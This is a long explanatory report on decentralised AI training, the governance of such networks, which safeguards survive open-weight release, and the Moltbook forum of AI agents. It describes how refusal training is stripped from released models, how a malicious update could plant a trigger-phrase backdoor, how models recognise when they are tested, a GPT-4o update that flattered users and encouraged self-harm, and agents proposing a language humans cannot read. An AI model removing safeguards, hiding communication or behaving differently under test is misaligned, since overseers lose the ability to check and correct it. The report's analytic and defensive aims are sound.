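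### Thirty steps alone, then a small update

Covenant-72B was trained with SparseLoCo, a method in which participants communicate less often and send much less data each time. Each participant starts a round with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. It then subtracts the new weights from the old ones to get one update covering all 30 steps. The participants exchange and average these updates, apply the average to the shared model and begin the next round. The copies drift apart during the 30 steps, so the result isn't identical to ordinary training, but the shared update makes them the same again before the drift grows large.

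SparseLoCo also compresses the update. It divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block. It then rounds each change to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The recipient also needs to know which of the 4,096 positions each change belongs to, and that takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096. A compressed block therefore takes up

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits,

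while an uncompressed block takes up

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.

Compression shrinks each update about 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants also send one update where ordinary training would send 30, so total traffic falls about 4,400-fold.

Permanently discarding 98% of the changes would damage the model, so each participant stores what it didn't send, multiplies it by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's changes. Suppose a weight should change by 1 every round, but only changes above 3 are large enough to send. The stored total rises from 1 to 1.95 and then to 2.85. In the fourth round it reaches 3.71, and the participant sends it. Participants therefore eventually send small changes that keep pointing the same way, without using bandwidth on changes that cancel out.

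Communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the chips were calculating about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights that approved participants trained over the internet, needed 8.3 minutes to synchronise. Lidin and colleagues report a limit of 500 megabits a second on each participant's download speed, which is inconsistent with the 70-second average. At that speed, 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes to download. Either the connections must have been several times faster, or the limit should be in megabytes. Most home connections would have been too slow in either case.

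### How the network checked strangers' work

Anyone who met the hardware requirement could submit an update, including people who had done no work or who wanted to spoil the model. A system called Gauntlet dealt with this by scoring updates. A validator measured the model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts, on a small sample of text before and after applying one participant's update. A larger fall in loss earned a better score, which helped decide which updates went into the average and who got paid.

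A lazy participant could copy someone else's update and still lower the loss. Gauntlet therefore gives each participant its own portion of the training text, and the validator tests the update on that portion and on other text. Someone who trained on the assigned portion should improve the model more on that portion than on other text. If the opposite happens, the participant gets a negative score. Testing every update thoroughly would be slow, so the validator tests only some participants in each round, runs quick checks on everyone, and keeps a running ranking. The system also scales every update relative to the median size so that nobody can dominate the average by submitting a very large one.

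These checks protect the model's ability to predict text, but they don't necessarily protect its users. An update could lower the loss on ordinary text and also teach the model to behave badly when a prompt contains a rare phrase. A test on small samples of ordinary text would probably miss this. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can also miss hidden behaviour, but it knows who has changed the weights.

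### A competent model, but an old standard

Covenant-72B learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule puts the cost of training at six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the changes. That gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

The main comparison is with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. K2, an open model with 65 billion weights, also trained in a data centre, scored 65.5%. Covenant-72B did worse than both on two tests of common sense. It scored 80.6% on HellaSwag, compared with Llama 2's 84.3%, and 75.9% on WinoGrande, compared with 80.4%. After further training to turn the models into chatbots, K2 scored 79.0% on school mathematics problems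 and Covenant-72B scored 63.9%.

Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute as Llama 2, but this doesn't show that training over the internet is more efficient, because developers learned a lot about choosing training text between 2023 and 2026. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes. The run shows that independent participants can produce a competent model of this size without one large data centre, though the model it matched was almost three years old.

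### Who controlled the run

At least 70 participants took part in the run at some point, but the system never combined more than 20 updates in a round, and the mean was 16.9. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and eight of them cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An average round therefore used the work of roughly 135 chips, or somewhat more because some participants contributed extra. The chips did not have to be in one building, but an ordinary person with a gaming computer could not join.

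The participants also relied on Cloudflare, an American internet company, where they uploaded their updates to storage accounts and downloaded everyone else's. This avoided having to connect dozens of private machines directly, but it meant that Cloudflare could interrupt the run. The validator determined which updates counted. Covenant AI's researchers chose the model's design and the training text, and they adjusted how fast the model learned when participation fell and again when progress slowed. They did the chatbot training separately, after the shared run had ended. Participants could leave at any time but had no vote on what sort of model they were building.

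Payments and coordination ran through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping control of a network that was said to have no ruler. The two had worked together on the paper that introduced Gauntlet. TAO fell 15% before partly recovering.

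The complaint concerned the triumvirate, a group of three people who hold the keys for approving network updates. Bittensor presented this as distributed governance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026). Dare said that in practice Steeves controlled the triumvirate and made changes alone. He also alleged that Steeves had cut off the tokens that Bittensor paid to Covenant AI's projects and had sold large amounts of TAO to pressure the company. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend those payments.

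These statements alone don't show who was right. But even if Steeves was, three people is a small group to approve updates for a network meant to prevent a few people from controlling AI. The ASI Alliance had a similar problem when its founders fell out over a treasury. In both cases a member could leave, and Covenant AI lost little by leaving because it had already finished and released its model. A dispute during training could have left the participants unpaid and the model half-trained.

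### Could such runs catch up with the leading laboratories?

In December 2025, while Covenant-72B was still in training, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the leading models had recently grown about 5-fold a year.

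If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. After *n* years it would be 1,000 ÷ 4ⁿ, which reaches 1 when *n* is about 5. Epoch estimates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, in mid-2031, probably because it started from less rounded figures. The estimate is very sensitive to how fast decentralised runs grow. If they grew 10-fold a year instead of 20-fold, the gap would only halve each year, and catching up would take ten years.

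Epoch doesn't think slow connections will prevent this, because developers have many ways to reduce traffic that they haven't yet combined. Covenant-72B used several of them. But a model learns less from the same compute when more groups train it separately. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

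The greater difficulty is finding enough chips. Epoch estimated that Covenant AI's training network was about 300 times slower than one of the largest AI data centres. It then looked at how large other networks of independent participants have become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest donated computing project. The Bitcoin network, whose operators earn money, is much larger, with equipment worth about $30 billion.

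| Run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Hypothetical: 100 days on a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Hypothetical: a network with as much money invested as Bitcoin | 3 × 10²⁷ |

A network the size of Folding@home could train something like the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One the size of Bitcoin's could have competed with the leading models of late 2025, but those models would have been surpassed by the time anyone built it. Epoch expects that networks could support decentralised runs at most 5,000 times larger than today's. At their present growth of 20-fold a year, runs would reach that size in under three years, sooner than the three to six years Epoch suggests. This further supports Epoch's conclusion that decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

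The 2026 runs have not kept to the trend either. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as the first run of Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights that approved participants trained over the internet. Another 20-fold increase over the largest runs Epoch counted would require more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. In October, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) argued in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that mismatched chips, unreliable connections and institutional firewalls remain unsolved problems at the scale widely shared training would need. In their own experiments across several universities, they trained models with only up to about one billion weights and used a central server.

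Money is another obstacle. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that contributors cannot earn this back if anyone can download the model for free. Some volunteers will help anyway, as they did with Folding@home, but probably not on the scale of the Bitcoin network. Long and colleagues work for Pluralis Research, a company that wants to solve the funding problem by training models that nobody can copy.

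### Agora: a model in pieces

Every participant in Covenant-72B had a complete copy of the model, whereas Pluralis's system, Agora, divides the model among participants. A language model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Agora groups these layers into seven stages and gives each participant's machine only one. Separate programs that hold no weights pass the text through the first stage, send the result to a machine holding the second, and continue through to the last. They then go back through the same machines in reverse so that each can calculate how to change its own weights. Several machines hold copies of each stage, so the run can continue when one disconnects.

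Pluralis tested Agora between 14 May and 23 June 2026 by training a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 machines contributed, more than half of them using Nvidia's RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming graphics cards. At most about 60 machines were active at once, and over the run machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Relative to the power of its chips, the system processed 63% as much text as a comparable data-centre run. The model's final loss was only slightly higher than that of a reference run in a data centre. Agora accepted much cheaper hardware than Covenant-72B, but its run used only about a fifteenth as much compute, at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.

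Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages and kept four machines in each of the five stages between. Only its machines averaged the weights, and it saved copies of every stage. A central service controlled who could join, assigned each contributor a stage and issued credentials that expired unless it renewed them. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized". No contributor was supposed to hold the whole model, but Pluralis had all the pieces and could have put them together.

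A contributor might try to do the same by leaving and rejoining under new names until it had collected every stage. Long and colleagues propose to prevent this by repeatedly changing the stages so that copies taken at different times don't work together. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4, for a total of 12. The system picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies the first stage by it while dividing the second by it. The stages now multiply by 6 and 2, which still makes 12. Later it does the same with 5, giving 30 and 0.4. Someone who copied the first stage before the second change and the second stage after it has 6 and 0.4, which make 2.4 instead of 12, so the stolen model gives wrong answers.

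In a real model, a large invertible matrix *T* takes the place of the random number. If *V* holds the last weights of one stage and *U* the first weights of the next, the system replaces *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. Their product is unchanged because *T* and *T*⁻¹ cancel. The machines then delete *T* and repeat the process with a new one, perhaps every 30 seconds.

Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to two small models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, and found almost no effect on the quality of their predictions. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed a model's answers by about 3%. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces by training it further took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch, so a thief would save at most 40% of the training text.

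The protection works only if no attacker controls many machines. For *S* stages, Long and colleagues estimate that the chance of collecting a matching set is roughly proportional to *pˢ*, where *p* is the attacker's share of the network. With 20 stages, doubling that share makes success about a million times more likely. Someone who can register many machines under false names is therefore a serious threat, and such registrations are hard to prevent in an open network. These changing weights do not appear in the published settings for the Agora run, so nobody has yet shown the method working with strangers on a large model.

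If Pluralis's method works at scale, it could remove one of the main dangers of decentralisation. People would have to use the model through the network, so safeguards that fail on private copies could still work, and the network's operators could correct a flaw for everyone at once. The method is also efficient enough to use all the time, unlike Goertzel's secret sharing.

It would not by itself give the network's owners a reason to refuse any request. Long and colleagues designed it so that contributors could charge for access, and owners who earn money from every request have a reason to allow more of them. A rival could also train an imitation on the model's answers. A network with no centre might also be hard to stop. Pluralis could have halted its 2026 run by turning off the machines in the first or last stage, but it hopes to build a version that doesn't need them. Kryś, Sharma and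 Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, write that people in the field recognise the lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

### What governments can still watch

Many proposals for governing AI rely on the large data centre as a chokepoint. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways that training is moving beyond a single data centre. A large company may spread a training run over several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or a community may pool machines that belong to many people. The first is mainly a way around electricity shortages, and it leaves one company in charge of a few enormous sites, so governments can still find the sites and know whom to question. Monitoring data centres therefore still works for the most powerful models, but it works badly for runs like Covenant-72B, where each site might have only eight chips.

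Reporting thresholds are easier to get around. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. A larger run could cross the threshold even if each participant's share stayed below it. Covenant-72B's average contributor supplied less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, and a cloud company that rented chips to one contributor would see only that share. Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could deliberately split a run among several cloud companies in this way. The companies might notice that their customers' machines were exchanging data, but only if they shared information with one another. The exchanges would also be harder to detect if the machines communicated every half an hour or so rather than constantly.

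A law can still count the compute of the whole model and require the organiser to report it. That would have worked for Covenant-72B and Agora, since each had a company behind it that published the details. It would fail if anonymous participants organised a run through software alone. Nobody has done this yet, but Pluralis and others are working towards it.

The new methods do less to undermine chip tracking. They change how chips can be connected, but a large model still needs about as many chips, or more, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant. A register of data-centre chips could in principle have identified the owner of every machine in Covenant-72B. It would have missed most of the machines in Agora, because shops sell gaming cards to anyone. That gap matters little for now, because reaching the European threshold at the speed of the Agora run would take about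 35 years.

Compute rules are weakest for developers who build on an existing model. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Independent machines can generate these attempts with little communication. In the INTELLECT-2 run, more than 800 machines helped train an existing model with 32 billion weights this way. Some of the compute-intensive work had already taken place in somebody else's data centre, so thresholds that count only the initial training would not apply to what the participants added. Anyone can take this route once a powerful model's weights are public.

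A pause in AI development would also put more strain on these measures. If governments stopped the largest data centres from training bigger models while decentralised runs continued to grow 20-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gap would close in about 2.3 years. Epoch's doubts about chip supply suggest that growth would slow before then. But governments could not count on that, so a pause of several years would have to cover the smaller networks as well.

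## Open-weight models: which safeguards survive release

No network of independent participants has trained a leading model, but several companies publish the weights of models that trail the leaders by only a few months. These open-weight models are usually trained centrally and become decentralised only when they are released. Because companies have been releasing them for years, they provide a good deal of evidence about which safeguards work without a central operator.

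### A few months behind

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek also make strong open-weight models.

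How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on the measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, which would make open-weight models look closer to the leaders on public benchmarks than they are.

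Open-weight models lagged about half a year behind closed models in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

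A model half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at 4 bits per weight, they take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk from the largest models (2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). That protection doesn't last long, because smaller models catch up. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models from at most a year earlier.

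### What developers lose and others gain

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor or vet the people who run their own copies, ban their accounts, or correct the model for everyone at once.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone install it or delete the old one.

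Some developers release filters alongside a model to block harmful requests and answers, but users can switch them off. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it is released with the model, but people have published thousands of models with their safeguards disabled. Ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because one skilled person can share the result. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

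Safeguards can also fail by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data for its own business may weaken the model's refusals. A flaw in a popular model can spread to all the products built on it, so a thousand apparently independent holders could fail together.

The case that release increases misalignment is weaker. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does. Z.ai helped write the framework and has a commercial interest in open weights, but Tse and colleagues are frank about misuse, so the omission probably isn't just self-serving.

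People outside the developer gain a good deal when a model's weights are released. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which they usually can't do through a company's online service. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made it possible to do independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. A business can keep using a model after its maker raises prices or closes down, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to that language. Open weights also give defenders tools they control, and make countries and companies without a leading model less dependent on those that have one.

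Some of these benefits do not require full release. A developer can give selected researchers complete access to a model without publishing it, although the developer then chooses its own critics. Privacy and independence from a supplier are harder to provide without release, because they depend on having a copy that the developer cannot monitor or switch off.

### Testing what an attacker could make

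A developer that can't recall a model needs to know before release what an attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could modify the model but not build one like it from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to remove nearly all the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

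According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to what the company calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

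In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but it improved only slightly and still performed worse than o3. Neither model could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints. The modified model often failed for mundane reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released the original model.

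This study's strength is that it tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into, whereas many developers test only the model they publish. But a determined attacker might do better than Wallace and colleagues, who acknowledge that they used small training sets and fairly simple tools. They also didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added.

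The results also date from 2025. People can still download gpt-oss-120b and improve it with methods and tools that didn't exist then, so a test before release can't establish how dangerous the weights will be later. Newer models are also more capable to begin with. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks suggest that a developer repeating the study on a leading open-weight model now might get much less reassuring results.

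Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported deliberately training it for harm before release. Testing is also getting harder because, as Tse and colleagues point out, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Even so, testing is one of the most useful measures available because it happens while the developer can still decide not to release the model.

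### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filter searched each document for related words, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document with at least two of these words, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

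The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the dangerous subjects and about as well on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after the main training could withstand. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard.

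This is impressive compared with other safeguards, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend at least 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a short attack could easily run a longer one, but suggest that finding good training material may be harder. The material they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody yet knows how much protection the difficulty of finding such material provides.

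Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about the dangerous subjects well when given a passage that contained the answer. Someone who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model, but an agent that can search for and combine many sources could be more useful. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, made it harder for the models to use such passages. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information.

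Incomplete filtering of training data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several collections of biology text by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect compared with a similar model trained without the cut. Filtering also suits biological dangers better than cyberattacks. Knowledge about pathogens comes from a fairly small set of documents, so a developer can remove much of it. But the skills a model uses to find and repair software flaws include most of those it needs to attack software, and filtering them out would make it worse at ordinary programming.

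The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and not very capable, and most of the tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights. A larger model might use the remaining facts to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is still the most promising of the safeguards that stay inside a model, at least for biology, but nobody has shown that it works on a leading model.

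### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers try to make a finished model resist tampering, but their defences have often worked better in their own tests than in other people's. Casper and colleagues found that developers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers usually break the best defences within several hundred training steps.

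*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. An attack counted only if the model kept most of its general ability, since a model that complies but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker. No model withstood every attack. Most of the models were small, but the results give no reason to trust a large model's refusals after release.

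A developer could instead train a model so that its dangerous abilities are in a separate part, then leave that part out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only on a small scale. They also describe hardware that would run a model only with authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated that for a leading model either. If such hardware worked, its maker or the model's developer would regain some control, and the weights would be less decentralised.

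### Delays, hosts and limits outside the model

Staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still correct or withhold a model. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot also delayed the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, making the model available on its servers on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not to discover the cleverest misuse or prepare society for a new kind of attack.

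A delay is most valuable when people use it to strengthen their defences. Open-weight models' lag behind closed models already provides a similar delay, because closed models show what open-weight models will be able to do several months later. But staged release works only if the developer is willing to stop. The earlier stages offer no protection if the developer has already announced a date for releasing the weights and expects to keep it whatever the tests find.

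Companies that host models can restore some of the lost controls. Sites such as Hugging Face distribute the weights, while cloud companies run models for customers who lack the hardware. A distribution site can remove a model altered for harmful purposes, but users can upload it again under another name. Casper and colleagues report that such sites already struggle to find everything that breaks their rules. Researchers are developing ways to trace an altered model back to the original, which would help, but a determined person can often defeat these methods.

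A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still check its customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts after the weights are released. Since few people can run a model with 3 trillion weights at home, rules for cloud companies could cover most users of the largest models. They wouldn't cover a state or criminal group with its own chips, and they would cover fewer people as smaller models improved. Monitoring would also take away some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive.

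Some safeguards don't depend on the model. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence may need to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Tse and colleagues include making such checks mandatory among the measures that would make society more resilient. The checks are less useful if even one supplier skips them, because an attacker can order from that supplier. They also don't stop someone who can make the DNA without ordering it, or who uses an organism found in nature.

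Cybersecurity has no single supplier that could check every attack, but software companies can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A shorter delay would have reduced the value of GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks, and of the same attacks made with any other model. Measures like these are slower and more expensive than adding a refusal to a model, but nobody can remove them by altering the weights.

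### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers anywhere who offer general-purpose models in the EU. It exempts them from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and certain other information public. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

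The EU AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they intend to release the weights. A company that modifies a model can also become responsible for it under the rules if the changes significantly alter its abilities or risks.

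In the United States, the clearest duties come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whether or not they publish the weights. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act doesn't require the state's approval before release.

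These laws are most useful before release, when a developer can still act on what it finds in testing. After release, a duty to report incidents covers only those the developer hears about, and a duty to protect weights from theft has no purpose once anyone can download them. The laws also don't settle who is to blame when an anonymous person removes a model's safeguards and somebody else uses the result to cause harm. Tse and colleagues regard that as an open question.

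### Small steps add up

Supporters of open weights argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a second one gives an attacker little extra help. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish.

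The argument correctly accounts for what an attacker could have done without the model, but small additions can accumulate. Suppose, with invented units, that a model becomes catastrophically dangerous at 100 and the best open-weight model is at 80. A developer releases one at 83 and points out that it adds only 3. A rival then releases one at 86 and says the same. If the pattern continues, the seventh release reaches 101, although none added more than 3. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

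The estimated added risk of releasing an open-weight model also depends on which models it is compared with. A closed model may be just as capable, but its developer can ban users and withdraw it. Treating the two as equivalent assumes that attackers can already get round those controls whenever they like. Comparing the new model only with older open-weight models avoids that assumption, but makes each release part of the baseline for the next.

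Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. That is reasonable while the best closed models are fairly safe to release, but becomes less so as they improve. If the best closed model is far above the level at which release becomes dangerous, an open-weight model could be much less capable and still be too dangerous to publish.

A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop the series at 100, but only if every capable developer observed it. The limit would have to bind companies in both China and the United States, because a developer that stops alone may delay the danger by only a few months.

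## Moltbook: a public network of AI agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through its user's email, calendar and other services. Moltbook's operation was decentralised in that thousands of people ran agents, but many of the agents depended on models whose weights a few companies kept private.

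Moltbook became famous within days because its agents seemed to be organising themselves. Some discussed their own consciousness or founded a religion, and others called for the end of humanity or proposed a language that people could not read. Researchers soon found that people were behind much of this. Their research also provides some of the best evidence so far on what happens when many privately owned agents meet on an open network.

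### Who ran what

To set up an OpenClaw agent, its owner installs the program, connects it to a model and describes the agent's personality and tasks in text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that these files stay on the owner's system and that Moltbook cannot read them. The site's operators therefore had no direct way to check what an owner had told an agent to do.

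OpenClaw wakes the agent on a schedule, which was about every 20 minutes in the experiment in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Each time, the agent read a file of instructions to check its notifications, answer comments on its posts and complete several other steps. Agents on the public site typically woke at intervals of four hours or more.

An agent's reasoning happens in a language model, which usually runs on a company's servers. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a search for model names in the posts of 10,465 agents that had introduced themselves on Moltbook. Of the about 1,290 agents that named an identifiable model, 1,014 named Anthropic's Claude, 82 named Google's Gemini and 35 named OpenAI's GPT models. These figures are rough, because most agents named no model and the search also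 counted "Opus", "Sonnet" and "Haiku", which are versions of Claude but also ordinary words. Even so, they suggest that a large share of the agents relied on one company.

| Part of the system | Who controlled it | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Its owner | That agent |
| The model | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others | Every agent using that company's servers |
| OpenClaw | Its creator, Peter Steinberger, and other contributors | Nothing already installed, though they could publish fixes |
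| Moltbook | Schlicht's small team | The forum, but not the agents themselves |

### Counting the agents and their owners

At the end of January, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, because the site did not limit registrations. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

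Most registered agents did little or nothing. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports 2.85 million registered agents on 3 March, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents, which wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Many of the posts were spam. Of 68,228 posts collected from the first 12 days for *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), 58% were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens, and only 4,217 agents wrote the rest.

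A few accounts could dominate the forum. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person was running all four. Their activity then almost stopped, which Li attributes to the site's intervention.

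### How much did the agents do by themselves?

Li also used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting without human prompting. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who keeps stepping in will make the intervals irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

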